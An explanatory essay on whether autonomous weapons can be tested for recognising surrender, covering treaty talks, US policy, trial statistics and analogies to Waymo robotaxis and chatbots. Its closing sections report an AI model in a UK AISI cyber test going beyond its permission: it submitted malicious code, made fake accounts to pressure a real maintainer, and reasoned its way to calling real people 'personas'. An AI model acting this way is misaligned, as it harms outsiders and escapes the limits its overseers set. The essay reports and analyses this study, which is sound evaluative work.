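Sparrow thinks the most promising of the four approaches is to confine autonomous weapons to certain kinds of warfare. Recognising surrender is hardest when the targets are infantry or irregular fighters in cities or jungle. Ships and submarines surrender in fewer ways, and they use signals such as lights and flags that machines can already detect reasonably well.

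His example is the American Mk 60 CAPTOR, a mine that releases a torpedo. Its designers intended it to attack only submerged enemy submarines. A submarine normally surrenders by surfacing, which takes it outside the mine's target profile, so the mine can avoid attacking it without having to recognise the surrender. Testers could check whether the mine ignores surfaced vessels, which requires no judgement about intentions. The crew would still be at risk if they tried to surrender by underwater telephone, or if damage prevented them from surfacing.

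Sparrow also treats combat between aircraft as a safe setting, because pilots have no widely agreed way to surrender. This is less convincing, because a pilot who makes his intention to surrender clear is protected even without a standard signal. The weapon would also have to spare aircrew who had parachuted from a damaged aircraft.

Confining a weapon to one setting works only if the weapon stays there and the setting doesn't change. A weapon tested against submarines in the open ocean might perform differently in a crowded harbour.

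### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants the strictest limit on targets, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in any setting. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty wording against developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons with a target profile that otherwise represents a person.

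A further clause would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude objects that become targets only because of how people use them. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

Besides its legal argument about the risk to "wounded, sick or surrendering combatants", the ICRC fears that weapons built to target people would spread to armed groups and police forces. It also has a moral objection, stated in the title of a post on its law blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). Anyone who accepts that objection would want the ban even if a weapon could recognise every surrender. But the ban would also rule out the patient, accurate machine that Arkin hopes for, if engineers ever built it, and that would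 be a loss to someone who cares only about reducing wrongful attacks.

Compliance would be easier to check than an error rate, because a reviewer could inspect the target profile to see whether it describes people. A profile of a rifle or a muzzle flash would be harder to judge, because it contains no human figure but a weapon using it would fire at whoever was holding the gun. Whether such a profile "otherwise represents" a person is open to argument, so Canning's weapons might or might not be legal under the ban.

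The ban would not protect everyone who surrenders. A tank crew could still be inside a vehicle that an autonomous weapon was allowed to attack. Soldiers like Anitin would still face drones with human pilots, which the ban does not cover.

### The treaty talks

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts spent three years drafting "elements" that a future agreement could contain. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no wording on people who are hors de combat. It specifically prohibits attacks on civilians, but mentions combatants only in a clause for cases that no treaty covers, where they and civilians "remain under the protection and authority of the principles of international law".

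The draft requires states to follow humanitarian law as a whole, including the rules on surrender. It also restricts autonomous weapons to "military objects", though the stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians. That restriction was gone from the draft by August 2026, and the ICRC objected both to its removal and to the lack of any ban on targeting people.

The experts also argued about human control. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to a phrase about people being able to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system", saying that constant human control was contrary to the notion of autonomy and impossible in practice. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control. These delegations would therefore have found it hard to accept a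 requirement for human permission before each attack.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its definition covers a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operating it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari warns that the combination of networked sensors and weapons that meets this definition may change with circumstances. States might then struggle to decide what to examine in a weapons review.

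Even supporters of a treaty saw the experts' text as a compromise. Austria called a late draft a minimum basis for moving forward, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) still counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate from the text. Midway through the CCW's review conference that November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement.

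The conference ended on 20 November without agreeing to negotiate legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. It told the experts to keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the adopted final document. The table compares the decision with two of the proposals states had made.

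| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Adopted decision | A document whose legal status is still open | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

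The United States argued that states could update a non-binding document more easily, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states wanted to settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of discussing them all again beforehand. The experts must work by consensus, so a single state can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Its proposed ban on targeting people is still not among the agreed elements.

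The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and 日本時事新聞 reports that China abstained. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so even one that included the ICRC's ban might not cover several of the armies best able to build these weapons.

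## Could any test show that a system honours these protections?

Governments have rules for checking new weapons before using them, but neither the main treaty provision nor the main American policy sets a standard for recognising surrender.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. Article 36 lets each state decide how to test the weapon, how often it may fail and who checks the results, and it does not require anyone to publish them.

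The ICRC reads the duty as requiring the reviewer to be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in the circumstances where the army would normally expect to use it. The reviewer of a mine that attacks submerged submarines might hardly need to consider surrender, but the reviewer of a drone that attacks infantry must. The reviewer must also be able to predict what the weapon will do. If new software changes how it selects or attacks targets, the state must review it again. The ICRC thinks rigorous reviews should already stop some autonomous weapons and restrict others, but it does not think they can replace a treaty, because states disagree about what the existing law requires.

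### What the American directive requires

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policies. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. It also requires a weapon to break off an attack or request input from an operator if it cannot finish within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

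Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. The main exemptions cover supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles, so a weapon that picked out people to attack would need both approvals. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals for urgent military need.

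The directive does not mention surrender and sets no maximum error rate. It requires an under secretary to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but does not specify those thresholds.

Its main category of error, the "unintended engagement", also fits surrender badly. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be targets. Suppose a commander sends a weapon against the soldiers in a trench and it kills one who has his hands up. The better reading is that this was an unintended engagement, because a commander who means to obey the law does not intend to attack anyone who has surrendered. But an official could argue that the dead man was among the intended targets, and a test programme built on that reading would not count his death as an error.

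The directive's definition of failure adds that reducing risk does not mean "never engaging targets". The goal is "acceptable levels" of unintended engagement, and officials decide what is acceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks when it came out.

The policy may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. It also required standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a draft dated 3 November, still takes the American definition from the 2023 text, so it is unclear whether a new version has replaced it. The memorandum does not mention surrender either. It defines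 reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so somebody would still have to specify what a weapon must do when a person raises their hands to surrender.

### The same gesture in different circumstances

In most public tests, software names a gesture or answers a written question. To find out whether a weapon honours the protections, testers would have to put the whole weapon in front of people and see whom it attacks. An army could do this by removing the warhead and scoring hits with the kind of laser equipment already used in exercises.

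Testers could stage pairs of scenes in which people move the same way but one legally relevant fact differs. In one pair, soldiers jump from a truck and run, and the attackers have dropped leaflets promising safety to anyone who abandons his vehicle in one scene but not in the other. In another pair, a wounded man crawls six metres, towards a medic in one scene and towards a machine gun in the other. A weapon that reacts only to posture and movement will treat both scenes alike, so it will get one wrong. Other pairs would change something that should not matter, such as the pattern of a uniform or a man's skin colour, to check that the weapon's behaviour stays the same.

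The weapon needs access to the fact that differs between the two scenes. Testers could, for example, include the leaflet in its mission data. If both scenes produce identical data, no machine or person could use that data to tell them apart, and the testers should instead ask whether the army ought to have supplied a better sensor.

Test scenes should also follow the signalling conventions of several countries and continue after the first signal. Armies differ in what they take a white flag to mean, and that affects what people do after it is shown. The weapon should spare the bearer in every case, so a test that ended when the flag appeared would not show whether the weapon could handle what people did next.

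Role-players would open sealed instructions telling them to surrender, fake a surrender, keep fighting or act wounded. The weapon's operators would not know who had which instruction. Some role-players should be told only to make clear that they give up, with no list of gestures, because soldiers like Ruslan Anitin invent their own. None of the role-players should have appeared in the weapon's training data, for the reason Varga gave when he criticised the rescue-gesture study.

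### Who writes the answer key

Testers need to score the weapon against an answer key, or ground truth, based on what each role-player expresses and does, because Article 41 depends on that. The sealed instructions aren't enough, because they record what he intends. If a role-player raises his hands, waits ten seconds and then draws a pistol, the text of the article protects him for those ten seconds and makes him a lawful target afterwards. A key that labelled him "fake" throughout would penalise a weapon for holding fire when the law required it. The key therefore has to record each change in a person's status and when it happens.

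Many scenes will have no agreed answer. A panel of lawyers and experienced soldiers from several countries could judge them, first from the data the weapon had and then from a full recording. The panel should see some scenes with the two sides' uniforms swapped. Major Reitz's students reached opposite conclusions about the same thigh wound depending on which side the wounded soldier was on, and other experts may do the same without noticing.

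The testers should then publish the panel's disagreements along with its majority answers. Suppose the experts are unanimous on 80% of scenes and split six to four on the rest. An expert picked at random will agree with the majority 92% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6). A weapon that also scores 92% against the majority answers is doing about as well as a typical panel member. One that scores 98% may have learned this panel's habits, which another country's lawyers might not share.

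It makes more sense to score the scenes on which all the experts agreed separately from those on which they were divided. When the experts were unanimous, an attack on a protected person is clearly an error. When they were divided, the testers can report how often the weapon fired and how the experts split, and let the reviewer decide whether that is tolerable. A high score on the unanimous scenes alone would overstate how well the system performs, because those scenes are the easiest.

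### From the label to the trigger

Testers should score what the weapon does as well as what its software recognises, because recognition can come too late. If a diving drone's last chance to turn away comes two seconds before impact, it will hit a man who raises his hands one second before impact, even if its software recognises the gesture. Testers could vary the moment of the gesture and report the latest one that still saves the person. They should also keep watching after the weapon has held fire, to check whether it attacks the man who surrendered when he scratches his face a minute later, whether it responds if he picks up a rifle, and whether it loses track of which of two men surrendered when they walk past each other.

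Testing a single drone may not be enough. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do this without an operator. If one drone spares a man who surrenders but the network still lists him as a target, the software may send another drone to kill him, even if both drones passed their own tests. The trial should therefore include the software that gives the orders, and check that when one drone recognises a surrender, that information reaches the others.

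Soldiers should go through the same trial as the weapon. One group would watch the same video for the same number of seconds and decide whether to fire, which would supply part of the missing human baseline. Another group could face the role-players in person, because someone on the spot may notice things the camera misses. Each group and the weapon would receive two scores, one for wrongful attacks and one for mistaken sparing.

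### What a clean record proves

Even if the weapon holds fire in all of *n* trials with people who have surrendered, its true failure rate may be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

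If a weapon completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. A single failure in those 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Independent trials are hard to arrange. If 20 actors each surrender 50 times, a weapon that responds correctly to one actor will probably do so again when that actor repeats the surrender, so repeats add less information than new actors would. Statisticians measure this similarity as a within-actor correlation, ρ, and adjust for it by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per actor. With 50 trials per actor and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8. The 1,000 trials are then equivalent to about 93 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

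The testers need more actors, because filming more trials with the same 20 barely helps. Those trials can never count as more than 100 independent ones (20 / 0.2), however many there are.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent trials | Actors needed if each performs 50 times (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 60 | 13 |
| Above 1% | 300 | 65 |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 648 |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 6,480 |

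The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and it cannot be estimated from a test with no failures because every result is the same. Besides actors, trials may share a field, a camera, the weather or a director with fixed ideas about how people surrender, and these can also make the trials resemble one another.

A weapon can also fail rarely on average but dangerously often in some conditions. Four national conventions, three distances, three levels of light, and air with or without smoke make 72 combinations. A thousand trials spread evenly would give each combination about 14. Even if those 14 trials are independent and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for that combination is about 19%. A weapon that attacked one surrendering person in ten in smoke at night would have a 23% chance of passing all 14 trials in those conditions. To rule out a failure rate above 1% in every combination,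 the testers would need 21,600 trials without a failure.

Manufacturers can also keep submitting new versions until one passes. A weapon that misses 1% of surrenders has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 trials with no failures allowed. If a company submits 20 versions with that same miss rate, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The reviewer therefore needs to know about the versions that failed.

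The Department of Defense wants testers to use simulation whenever feasible to recheck software after changes. A computer could simulate 30,000 surrenders overnight, but the resulting bound on the failure rate would apply only to simulated people, whose movements all come from the same program. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures, which testers can then try to reproduce with real people, than for showing that failures are rare.

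### What actors cannot supply

The worst problem with staged scenes is in testing for feigned incapacitation. One actor plays an unconscious person, and another plays a person pretending to be unconscious. Both lie still with their eyes closed. The answer key labels them differently, but both are conscious and their bodies need not differ. Testers can't ethically knock volunteers out for a weapons test. If the weapon did tell the two apart, it would probably be detecting something about the staging, such as a pistol-shaped bulge that only the actors playing pretenders had.

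Footage of real casualties is better evidence. Medical records might establish that a man was unconscious at a particular minute, regardless of how he looked from above. But records exist mainly for people who were reached and treated, so the test would leave out those who died alone.

Surrender is easier to stage, because its legal meaning depends on conduct that an actor can reproduce. But an actor knows that nobody will kill him, so he is unlikely to shake so badly that he cannot undo his rifle sling, to freeze halfway or to run the last stretch as Anitin did. Military exercises might come closer to a real surrender, with tired soldiers, real smoke and no script. Soldiers on exercise also know they are safe, but they would not be performing gestures for a camera. CSIS wants American forces to start trying out autonomy in their exercises.

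Enemies also interfere with weapons. The ICRC points out that hacking, false signals and other deceptions are more common in war than in peacetime, which makes autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war. Testers can reproduce some of this interference on a range by jamming the link or blinding a sensor, but the result will still depend on how inventive they are.

### Opponents and engineers after the test

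Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adaptive opponents, so the testers might hire a team to fool the weapon and pay it for each success. This would be better than testing on a fixed set of scenes. However, an enemy could still find tricks the team didn't think of, because the team has only weeks or months, while the enemy has the rest of the war and can watch what the weapon does to his own soldiers.

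If an army publishes a test that reveals which signals make its weapon hold fire, enemy soldiers will learn how to surrender and also how to fake it. If the army keeps the signals secret, outsiders cannot check its claims and sincere soldiers have to guess how to surrender. Ukraine published its procedure for surrendering to drones, but it could accept the risk of fake surrenders because operators were watching and troops were waiting to search whoever arrived.

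The weapon's owners will adapt too. The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. This is useful when they find a fault, but the weapon in the field may soon differ from the one that passed. If people exploit the weapon by faking surrender, and engineers respond by setting it to require stronger evidence, the earlier results for people who surrender sincerely no longer apply. The directive calls for new tests after such changes to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. An army that updated its weapon every month and wanted to rule out failure rates above 0.1% each time would need 36,000 trials a year without a failure.

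Even that would not be enough for a weapon that keeps learning during its mission. Lundgren and Wood write that almost certainly nobody could give such a weapon the testing it needs before an army may use it. The ICRC goes further on the law and considers weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how they apply force after an attack has begun, in ways the user did not foresee.

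### Failures that nobody counts

Armies could continue testing a system in the field, where it encounters real people. The directive calls for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and CSIS wants systematic analysis after missions. Both depend on somebody noticing the failures.

A wrongful attack is easy to miss. A weapon that mistakes a surrendering man for a fighter will record that it hit a fighter, because the record comes from the same software that made the mistake. If the weapon is a drone that explodes on impact, it destroys its own camera, and if the enemy holds the ground, the attackers may never see the body. The surrendering man's comrades may have seen him raise his hands, but the army that killed him has reason to doubt an enemy's accusation.

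Suppose 100 of 10,000 strikes hit people who had surrendered, and investigators learn of five. The official rate will be 0.05%, although the true rate is 1%. Nobody can correct the figure without knowing what share of these strikes the investigators found.

A weapon's mistake is much easier to notice when it wrongly spares a fighter than when it wrongly attacks one, because the spared fighter may shoot someone. If engineers adjust the weapon in response to reported errors, they will hear about soldiers it should have attacked but seldom about those it should have spared. Even honest engineers could therefore make the weapon steadily more dangerous to people who surrender, while their own data showed it improving.

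Independent auditors could counter this by examining a random sample of strikes, including those the weapon logged as successes. If 1% of strikes were wrongful, a sample of 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. The auditors would need video from before each strike, without the weapon's own labels and preferably transmitted before the weapon exploded. These recordings would be missing where the enemy was jamming the radio link, which is where an army most needs autonomy.

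### Nobody tests soldiers this way

One objection is that demanding statistical proof from a machine looks like a double standard, because armies do not require it of soldiers. Recruits are told the rules and do some exercises before they deploy, but they do not have to accept 30,000 surrenders without a mistake. Some soldiers then kill people who have given up.

The objection is partly right. If a weapon only has to match careful soldiers, and they miss 5% of surrenders, about 60 independent trials without a miss would show that it was no worse than they are in the conditions of the test. Enormous numbers of trials are needed only if the weapon must be nearly perfect. Soldiers might also do badly in the same trial, and critics of autonomous weapons should want to know if they do.

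But besides a soldier's exam results, armies rely on people's long experience of how others apply a rule to new cases. A recruit who spares a man with both hands up will probably recognise that a man with one arm broken and the other raised is also surrendering, although nobody taught him that case. Software that passes the same exercise may have learned something different from what its trainers meant, such as how six particular actors move. A few good results are therefore stronger evidence about the recruit than about the software.

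Armies also supervise soldiers and can punish them. The Protocol requires states to teach their forces the law and commanders to prevent and suppress breaches. Sergeant Blackman, for example, went to prison. The threat of prison can deter soldiers and may also deter the people who build and launch the weapon, but it cannot deter a program. Even for soldiers, this safeguard is limited. Blackman's case came to light because a marine's camera was running, and many killings leave no such evidence. Soldiers who knowingly kill a prisoner are also punished more readily than those who honestly misread a gesture, which is the error a recognition test measures.

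Identical software creates a risk that soldiers do not, because every copy has the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 enemy soldiers have learned to surrender by kneeling with their hands behind their heads. If they face 1,000 different soldiers, each with an independent 1% chance of misreading the posture, about ten will die. If they instead face 1,000 copies of one weapon, and there is a 1% chance that its software has a blind spot for this posture, the expected number of deaths is still ten. But there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. A force with that blind spot would leave those soldiers no way to surrender, even if nobody had intended to deny them quarter.

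Using identical software also has advantages. Test results from one copy apply to every other copy running on the same equipment, whereas testing one soldier reveals little about the next. Engineers who find the blind spot can fix it in every weapon at once. They can also test the software on a thousand slight variations of the same scene, and it can be run without any memory of the earlier attempts, which a soldier would remember.

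These differences justify testing the machine in more detail than the recruit, especially for blind spots that every copy would share. But holding it to a lower error rate than soldiers achieve would require a separate moral argument, such as the one Sparrow gives for near perfection.

### Claims a test can support

A test can show conclusively that a weapon is unfit. If the weapon repeatedly fires at people who have dropped their rifles and raised both hands in daylight at 50 metres, the reviewer does not need a larger sample or a panel of experts to reject it. Such failures would be worth looking for first because they take little testing to find.

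Passing a test supports much narrower claims. A reviewer might be able to report that a particular version of a weapon, with a particular camera, held fire for all of 300 different people who dropped a rifle and raised both hands, in daylight, at distances of 50 to 150 metres. If the trials were otherwise independent, the reviewer could add that the weapon's failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1%. The report could also say that the weapon made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers who watched the same video, without sparing more lawful targets.

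Testers can check some of the weapon's functions without judging anyone's intentions. They can measure how late it can abort an attack, and check whether it ever fires without an operator's permission and whether it stops when it loses contact. Engineers may even be able to prove some of these properties from the design.

A test could prove even less about incapacitation. It could show that the system holds fire on motionless people with no weapon within reach, regardless of why they are lying there. That rule would protect many unconscious soldiers without requiring the system to detect that they are unconscious. It would not protect an unconscious soldier who had fallen on his rifle, and no staged test could show that the system recognised that he was unconscious.

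A weapons review could turn these results into conditions of use, since Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. The state might approve the weapon only for daylight and open ground, and only until the next software update. Directive 3000.09 already requires American commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing. A commander who sent the weapon into a smoke-filled town at night would have no test results to rely on and would need another way to make sure that people there could surrender.

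## What does this show about testing other rules that depend on context?

Many rules outside war also depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. The difficulties of testing for surrender apply to these rules only if they share the features that cause those difficulties.

Surrender has five such features. People can signal it in ways that no manual mentions, and their status can change within seconds. Fighters have a reason to fake surrender, and experts disagree about the right answer in some cases. Errors may be rare but deadly, so testers need many trials to show that errors are rare enough. The table gives rough judgements of how far three other rules share these features.

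| Feature | Surrender | Stopping for a school bus | Obeying police hand signals | Refusing harmful requests to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended signs | Yes | No | Partly, since officers improvise | Yes |
| Quick changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, as a conversation develops |
| Incentive to fake | Strong | Very weak | Weak | Strong |
| Disputed answers | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
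| Rare but grave errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the most dangerous requests |

A rule is easier to test if its signs are fixed, because testers can stage all of them. It is also easier to test if nobody gains by faking the signs. People will not start to behave differently once they learn how the machine reacts, so test results stay useful for longer.

Police hand signals are an intermediate case. An officer at a junction can wave a car through a red light or stop it at a green one. The car's software has to determine whether the person waving is an officer, a road worker or a pedestrian thanking the driver, and whether the wave is for this car or the one behind. But few people would gain by impersonating the officer, so testers could film real junctions and expect the gestures to stay typical. Roadworks raise a similar problem, because a lane that was open yesterday may be closed today.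 According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), the self-driving company Waymo issued a recall that June after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times.

### Robotaxis and school buses

The school bus rule looks like the easiest of the four to test. All 50 American states require vehicles to stop for a halted school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo's cars have still broken the rule repeatedly.

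On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month and announced it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo's engineers traced a fault to a conflict between two sensible rules. As the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software is designed to wait for school buses, but also to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. That version sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

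In these cases the cars had already stopped or begun to stop, so testing whether the software could detect a school bus would not have revealed the fault. The fault appeared only when the two rules conflicted, and a change to a third part of the software had triggered it. A weapon could fail in the same way if its software recognised a surrender but another rule, such as one for protecting nearby troops, took priority.

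Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. By late January 2026 the Austin school district in Texas had documented 23 violations, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall.

A different failure caused one of these. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin one January morning. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

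The software referred a doubtful case to a person instead of acting on it, as in one of the designs Nardacci lists for surrender. The person then gave the wrong answer. Testing the car alone would have missed this error, so a trial of any system that refers doubtful cases to people has to include those people and the images they see.

### What road data can measure

Austin's school buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the district has a record that does not depend on Waymo's software. An army often has only the record from the weapon that made the mistake.

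The cameras also photograph human drivers. Six vehicles passed the bus that January morning, and the NTSB describes the other five as passenger vehicles. One morning is too little data to estimate an error rate, and some drivers may have followed the cars in front. But a district could collect such records for a year and compare people with machines at the same stops, which nobody can yet do for surrender. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report does not give the figures.

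Road data can also show how far the cars drove for each error. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. Waymo linked 12 police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, to the software fault. At that weekly mileage, its cars drove about 14 million miles in those seven weeks, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation.

Miles are a poor measure of exposure for this rule, because a car driving at midnight is unlikely to meet a school bus. The useful figure is the share of encounters with stopped buses that ended in a violation. If a car meets a stopped bus once every 5,000 miles, the 14 million miles would include 2,800 encounters, and 12 violations would be about 0.4% of them. If it meets one only every 50,000 miles, the rate would be about 4%. Waymo could find the actual rate by counting encounters in its driving records. An army couldn't do the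 same for surrender, even with a full count of its strikes, because it can't count the people who tried to surrender to a drone that failed to notice them.

Even on the road, it has been hard to tell whether the repair worked. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March.

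Both statements can be true, since the later violations could all have happened before the spring. The published counts are harder to reconcile. Claims Journal gives 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta. But *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator (Topka, 2025), shows that the Austin district had already complained of 19 by 24 November 2025. If those are the same 19, most of them cannot have followed the update. The regulator may be using a different count.

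Waymo's lack of citations since March also has more than one possible explanation. At the rate of autumn 2025, ten weeks of school would have brought about 17 citations, so luck alone probably doesn't explain why there were none. The software may have improved. But both school districts had asked Waymo not to offer rides when children were travelling to and from school, and if its cars stayed away from school buses at those hours, they would seldom have passed one illegally. Police may also have issued fewer citations. Investigators can check each explanation against records.

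### The same words from an honest person and a liar

Requests to a language model share more of the difficulties of recognising surrender. Suppose a woman asks for help getting past the password on a laptop and explains that it belonged to her late father. A thief sends the same message about a stolen laptop. The right response depends on whether the sender is telling the truth, so a model that receives only the text cannot respond correctly to both.

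Testers could write both stories and label one sender a thief, but the label would record a fact they invented and withheld from the model. A better test would score how the model treats everyone who sends that message. Suppose 1,000 people send it and ten are lying. A model that always helps serves 990 honest people and ten thieves, while one that always refuses fails the 990. Helping is the better policy unless the harm from helping one thief is more than 99 times the benefit to one honest person.

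Many people would accept that trade for a laptop password. For instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm from helping one liar might outweigh the benefit of helping any number of honest students. Developers can therefore set different thresholds for different subjects. Armies do not have that freedom with surrender, because Article 41 protects each person who surrenders, however many others are faking.

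A chatbot can also respond in ways that fall between full help and refusal, such as asking a question, giving general advice or sending the person to the manufacturer, which can check proof of ownership. Testers should give credit for these responses, since a test that accepts only "help" or "refuse" would penalise a model for trying to find out more.

Developers also learn of one kind of error more easily than the other. An honest user who is refused may complain, but a thief who got help has good reason to keep quiet. Developers who rely on complaints will therefore tend to make the model more permissive. Similarly, engineers who hear mainly about people a weapon spared by mistake will tend to make it more likely to fire.

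Sometimes the stated context is true but does not cover what the model does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. The model had permission to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The testers had left its internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond its permission in ways that affected real people or organisations.

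In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer who approves the project's changes into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, although the model had described the people it was targeting as "personas".

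### Right answers and wrong conduct

AISI then investigated whether the model had simply lacked information. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They condensed its work so far into a summary, as operators routinely do in long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

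Evidence that an attack would be wrong changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four pieces of evidence added, most of its answers described an attack as harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample that the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

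The models' reasoning suggests one explanation, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They suspect that training models to complete tasks encourages motivated reasoning, but describe their evidence for this as indirect.

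Asking a model a question and giving it a task can measure different things. Researchers call a test valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Asking Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm someone was a reasonably valid test of whether it could recognise the harm, but a very poor test of whether it would hold back from attacking. The written law-of-war tests have a similar limit. A model could correctly explain why a man with raised hands is protected and then, halfway through a long mission, direct a drone at him. AISI's experiments covered only cybersecurity, so they do not show how often that would happen.

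Watching what a model does is better, but even good conduct can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reasons the models gave when they did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
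| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
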